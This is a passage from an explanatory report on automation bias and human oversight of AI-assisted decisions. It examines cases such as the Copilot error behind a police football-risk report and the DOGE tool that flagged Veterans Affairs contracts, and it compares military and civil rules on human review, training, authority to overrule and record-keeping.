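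Cooke attributes the one-sided evidence partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports an existing belief. The Dutch officers in the mock policing experiment similarly accepted advice that agreed with them. Copilot's mistake was more dangerous in one way, because it gave the police a new, precise-looking fact about a club they already regarded as high-risk, and anyone who already expected trouble had little reason to check it.

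People who had not used Copilot also failed to check. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody initially told Guildford about it. He told MPs on 1 December that the match had come from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that it came from a Google search and that his force did not use AI. He wrote to correct this on 12 January, 80 days after the meeting that received the report. If the senior officers who approved the report did not know about Copilot either, they relied too much on their staff's work rather than knowingly relying on AI.

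The person who ran the search is a clearer case of possible overreliance. The IOPC is investigating an allegation that a staff member obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It is also investigating Guildford and three serving officers, mostly over how they oversaw, checked or presented the evidence. By late August 2026, the IOPC had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

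### Contracts marked for cancellation

The US Department of Veterans Affairs used AI to review its contracts because it had so many. An executive order of February 2025 gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the department had roughly 90,000. At ten minutes per contract, the review would have taken about 90 people a month of full-time work.

An engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then led, built a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. ProPublica obtained the tool's code and results for *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (June 2025). The tool gave a language model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and prompted it to judge whether the service was essential. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning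 suitable for cancellation.

The tool also misread contract values, listing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. A reviewer who opened a single file might have accepted the figure, since a hospital contract can easily cost that much. Anyone who sorted the whole list by value would have seen the same number repeated a thousand times. Officials who process cases in batches can catch this kind of error in seconds, but only if someone looks at the batch as a whole.

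The department cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all. ProPublica identified at least two dozen that the tool had marked, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. It could not establish how many other marked contracts were cancelled, or whether the tool's label was the reason in each case. The engineer acknowledged mistakes and told ProPublica that he would never recommend that anyone simply act on his code's output.

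Whether officials over-relied on the tool therefore depends on what they did with its list. Spending ten minutes on each of the 2,000 marked contracts would take 333 hours, about a month's work for two people, so a fuller check was feasible if the department set aside the time. A reviewer would have needed the complete contract and help from someone who knew what the service was for. If she had read only the opening pages, as the tool did, she would have missed the same information, however carefully she read.

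### Errors that people can appeal

Military and civil errors can both do lasting harm, but a civil authority can often reverse its decision by restoring a benefit, reopening a case or signing a contract again, whereas nobody can reverse a strike. This is one reason for a civil office to accept more errors than a military headquarters does in exchange for speed, provided that it finds and corrects them.

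Appeals can correct only the decisions that people challenge. Suppose an office makes 100 wrong decisions, 20 people appeal and 15 win. The other 85 decisions stand, and a manager who counts only successful appeals will think the software is far more accurate than it is. The people affected by those 85 decisions may include those least able to appeal, such as people who are ill or have difficulty reading official letters.

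HIIG reports that Polish applicants did not know how the profiling mechanism worked or how its results would affect them. Someone who doesn't know that software has put her in a category may assume that an office offers her little help because her prospects are poor. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group that collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people, recommended that people be able to appeal against their profile.

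An appeal can also come too late. The Maccabi fans would still have missed the match if the safety group had admitted its mistake on 7 November. Some civil errors have no obvious person to challenge them. A patient who might benefit from a cancer study is unlikely to learn that the laboratory's maintenance contract has ended, let alone that a language model read only the contract's opening pages.

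Civil mistakes are often less visible than military ones. A destroyed school prompts an inquiry, but interviews based on wrong profiles look routine, even when there are a thousand of them. In Birmingham, questions about the police's evidence became public because someone leaked the 24 October report and *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about it. The newspaper's article appeared more than two weeks after the match.

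## What the rules on human oversight and training require

Most rules on AI in serious decisions require a person to make or approve the decision. Some also require training, the power to overrule the software, or records that let someone else check the decision later. Hardly any deal with how long the person has to decide.

### A human decision

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CNAS (2023), which annotated the new text, notes that the revision kept this wording. The Arms Control Association points out that the department again left the phrase undefined.

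American diplomats have argued at the UN that no single level of judgement suits every weapon. They have a point, because a crew defending a ship against missiles has less time to decide than a planner choosing a bunker to attack next week. But an undefined standard gives an officer little ground to object when her commander cuts a review from 10 minutes to 20 seconds. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, by Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA and that the United States has no government-wide policy covering police or border control.

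For civilian decisions, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Two court rulings in 2023 made it harder for an office to avoid the rule by having someone click "approve" on every case. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. The EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that officials nearly always follow might count as the decision, even with an official's name on the letter. That is less settled, because the credit case involved a separate company selling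 scores to lenders.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act allows more automated decisions than before, but people affected by a significant one can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

These tests are better at detecting approval without review than at detecting overreliance. An official who reads a file for ten minutes and then follows a wrong score counts as meaningfully involved by most standards. The special safeguards for automated decisions then no longer apply, and the claimant has to rely on whatever ordinary appeal exists.

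American federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, train the staff who operate them, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They can waive these requirements in some cases, and national security systems are exempt.

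### Software that only recommends targets

Rules on weapons may not cover the software that has caused most concern in recent wars. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out or rank targets for an operator, so it covers a targeting aid built into a missile launcher. It is less clear whether it covers a separate planning platform such as Maven. The software that labelled the trucks for the analyst at 14:06 would probably fall outside the directive if it only put a label on her screen. The chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship would probably fall outside it too.

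The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), has the same gap. It describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". A system would fall outside this description if an analyst approves its label and a pilot fires, because a person has intervened at both steps.

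The group's chair narrowed the description further in September 2026 by explaining the phrase "specific group of targets". According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, he meant a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. A system that chooses its own targets within a broad category still counts as autonomous. His explanation includes no test for deciding whether an officer who approves 50 names from a computer's list, but hardly looks at them, has determined the targets.

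The general law of war applies whatever software an army uses. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. If they doubt whether a school or a house is being used for military purposes, they must presume that it is not. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends partly on the time available, so an officer with one minute to decide may be required to check less. A commander who created the shortage of time should have a weaker excuse, because the duty also covers planning.

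Two softer instruments cover decision-support software directly. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers military AI in general but isn't legally binding. The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies across the ministry's AI projects and puts into practice its AI ethics principles, including one that human responsibility must be clearly established.

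### What survived the UN talks

The UN draft of December 2025 had an unusually direct clause on overreliance, which said that states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Other clauses called for understandable interfaces, realistic testing, and training in what a weapon's autonomous functions can and can't do. All these clauses used "should", and the part on automation bias described its measures as additional to states' legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign group, asked delegates in March to delete that phrase so that the measures could become legal rules.

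The wording on understanding then became weaker. According to the unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair told delegates that understanding "is difficult to ensure", so the new text would ensure only that a system "can be understood". He was right about the difficulty, but a weapon that can be understood after a week of studying its manual may still confuse an operator who hasn't had that time.

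The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's affirmation that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with international law. It blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text, which lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It does not list automation bias among the deleted references, so that clause may have survived.

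States also disagree about what the agreed text means. Turkey put on record that the references to human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. According to the unofficial transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important but said that each state should choose its form.

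That conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, failed to get negotiations started on a rulebook. The parties instead agreed to spend two years "elaborating" an instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the experts can recommend that it become a binding protocol, so a treaty remains possible. Even a binding treaty would not cover most decision-support software if it kept the draft's description of an autonomous weapon.

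### Time and information to decide

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed civilian rules on what a human overseer needs. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, border control and decisions on public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their outputs and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

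A court could read "support" to include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum. Awareness is also a low standard. A supplier might try to meet it with a line on every screen warning that the score may be wrong. A similar constant "Verify" prompt made no significant difference to Skitka's students. Article 14 also names only the error of over-relying on outputs, not that of rejecting correct ones. A warning that led officials to reject hundreds of correct scores would arguably still have made them more aware of automation bias.

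These duties do not yet apply. The 2026 Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in July. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Image-recognition software could therefore be subject to Article 14 when police use it but exempt from the whole Act when used only for military purposes.

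American defence policy has meanwhile put more weight on speed. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's 2023 strategy already aimed for faster "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Its January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military work around current AI. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than AI that is imperfectly aligned with what its users intend. The strategy does not repeal Directive 3000.09, and a commander can follow both because the directive requires "appropriate" judgement without setting a minimum time for it.

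At least one rule in medicine limits the pace of checking. US federal laboratory rules bar people who screen cell samples for cancer from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and require them to spread that number over at least eight hours. The laboratory must also set an individual limit for each screener, based on performance, and reassess it every six months.

A similar cap would help the welfare official with 200 outputs to check in a shift. Limiting her to 100 would give her 4.8 minutes for each instead of 2.4, and under the earlier search model she would find 47% of the errors instead of 27%. The office would have to hire a second official for the other half of the queue, which is the main reason to expect resistance. Officials also might not use the extra time well.

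### Authority to overrule

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the people overseeing high-risk systems to be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. For software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this two-person check for police, border and asylum authorities, the bodies most likely to make such matches under time pressure.

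Military rules focus on switching a weapon off. Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions, and the UN draft called for weapons that people can deactivate "in a timely manner". An off switch is useful when a weapon malfunctions, but less useful when a system produces a plausible but wrong label. The analyst then needs to be able to reject that one output without having to justify herself to an angry superior.

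Clerks in Poland could refuse a profile but seldom did, so a lack of formal authority was not the main problem there. Article 26 of the Act requires that a European official have real authority over the output, which gives her an argument against a manager who discourages refusals. However, the Act does not say how offices may measure her work.

### Legal duties to train

Training is the easiest duty to find in these texts. The Political Declaration's training clause comes closest to addressing overreliance, since it covers people who "use or approve the use of" military AI. They should understand a system's capabilities and limitations well enough to judge when to use it and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Directive 3000.09 requires training for operators and commanders of the weapons it covers. JSP 936 applies the principle that AI systems and their outputs must be "appropriately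 understood by relevant individuals".

In the EU, Article 4 of the AI Act originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. The Omnibus weakened this, so organisations now only have to support the development of AI literacy. Article 26 will still require trained overseers for high-risk systems once those duties begin. When an official uses a general chatbot to draft a briefing, only the weaker Article 4 duty applies.

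The weakening of Article 4 may not matter much, because there is little evidence that general lessons about AI reduce overreliance, and some evidence that practice with a system's own failures does. Neither version of the article requires such practice, such as showing welfare office staff the fraud scores that were wrong last year. M-25-21 comes somewhat closer because it requires agencies to assess operators as well as train them, although an agency could presumably meet the assessment requirement with a multiple-choice quiz.

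None of these rules sets a target for how many wrong outputs trained staff should catch or how many correct ones they may reject. An army can prove that all its analysts attended a course without knowing whether any of them got better at spotting wrong outputs.

### Records that allow a later check

Records can show that a decision was rushed, though too late to protect the person affected. High-risk systems under the EU AI Act must log events automatically, and organisations using them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a log shows that an official approved 150 scores at 20 seconds each, her employer will find it hard to claim that oversight was effective. Longer review times would not be equally strong evidence that oversight was effective, as the Berlin experiments showed.

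In defence, the public can see fewer records. Witnesses at a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026 wanted more, Military Times reported. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties identify any AI involvement, which the law does not specifically require. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked for post-operation reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly.

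The department may struggle to do even that. Its inspector general reported in May that work on civilian harm had lost staff, funding for a data platform had ended and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said at the hearing that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex AI system reached a recommendation. Investigators could still learn a lot from simpler records, such as what the analyst saw, when she saw it and how long she took.

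### Which rules secure time to check

| Rule | Does it cover software that only recommends? | What bears on time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon system | "Appropriate" judgement, undefined |
| Political Declaration | Yes, but it is not binding | Nothing specific |
| JSP 936 | Yes, within British defence | A principle that people must understand outputs |
| Draft UN text of December 2025 | No | "Context-appropriate" judgement, undefined |
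| Law of war | Yes | "Everything feasible" to verify a target |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk civil uses | "Necessary support" for overseers |
| GDPR Article 22 and the UK test | Yes, if human involvement is not real | A rushed signature may not count |
| M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact federal uses | A general duty of human oversight |

None of these rules sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. In war, the duty to do everything feasible comes closest, because a commander who could have delayed an attack to check a target may have to explain why he didn't. In civil decisions, the test of meaningful involvement comes closest, since an employer that allows only a few seconds per case risks having a court treat the decision as automated. Courts and investigators usually apply both the duty and the test after the harm has occurred.

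An organisation can choose to read the remaining rules as requiring little more than a signature. A conscientious manager can still use Article 26 to argue for more staff, and the definition of "appropriate" could one day include a time limit for particular weapons. But an office can meet most of the written duties and still give one official 400 outputs a day to review.

### Whether human approval is a real safeguard

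Governments and campaigners who agree on little else support human approval. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules to keep humans in control of force. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also want a treaty. Russia endorses human control too, but opposes new restrictions on autonomous weapons.

Their best practical argument is that a person can have information the software lacks. The child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania had the call and the family's records to go on, and a late human check stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. The legal argument is that duties in war fall on people and states, "not on machines", in the words of the UN draft. If an attack happens without a person deciding on it, it is harder to hold anyone to those duties.

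Critics doubt that the person approving can do what the law assumes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, argue that oversight of military AI meets the requirement for a human in the loop in name only, because incentives, automation bias and opaque systems undermine that oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes a stronger claim about supervised autonomous weapons, where a person can intervene but need not approve each action. It claims that short decision windows and automation bias "systematically" turn such supervision into rubber-stamping.

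The experiments don't support such a sweeping claim, at least for people who have to approve each output. Security analysts working quickly still caught about half of the false "safe" verdicts, and a 30-second limit did not reliably make people follow more wrong answers. A reviewer who catches half the errors is worth having, but the other half still get through, so having one is a poor reason to accept a system that would be too dangerous without review.

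In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the system and the people who built it, even if she had little control over what happened. This description fits an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds well if her commander chose both the software and the time limit, but it doesn't fit a police commander who has a week to check one football fixture.

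Approval can therefore both catch errors and shift blame in the same organisation. Whether it mainly catches errors or shifts blame depends on whether the person signing could have found the mistake, and whether anyone examines her superiors' responsibility when she misses it. The UN draft at least addressed superiors' responsibility, by tying individual accountability to a "responsible chain of human command and control".

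Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight, so the policies can lend legitimacy to faulty software. Green proposes that an agency should have to show that its staff can oversee an algorithm effectively before it relies on them to do so. For the welfare office, that would mean a trial at the real caseload with known errors among the scores. If reviewers failed, the office would have to shorten the queue or give up the software before any official had signed a wrong decision. Mysyshyn wants similar tests for military AI, under realistic time pressure.
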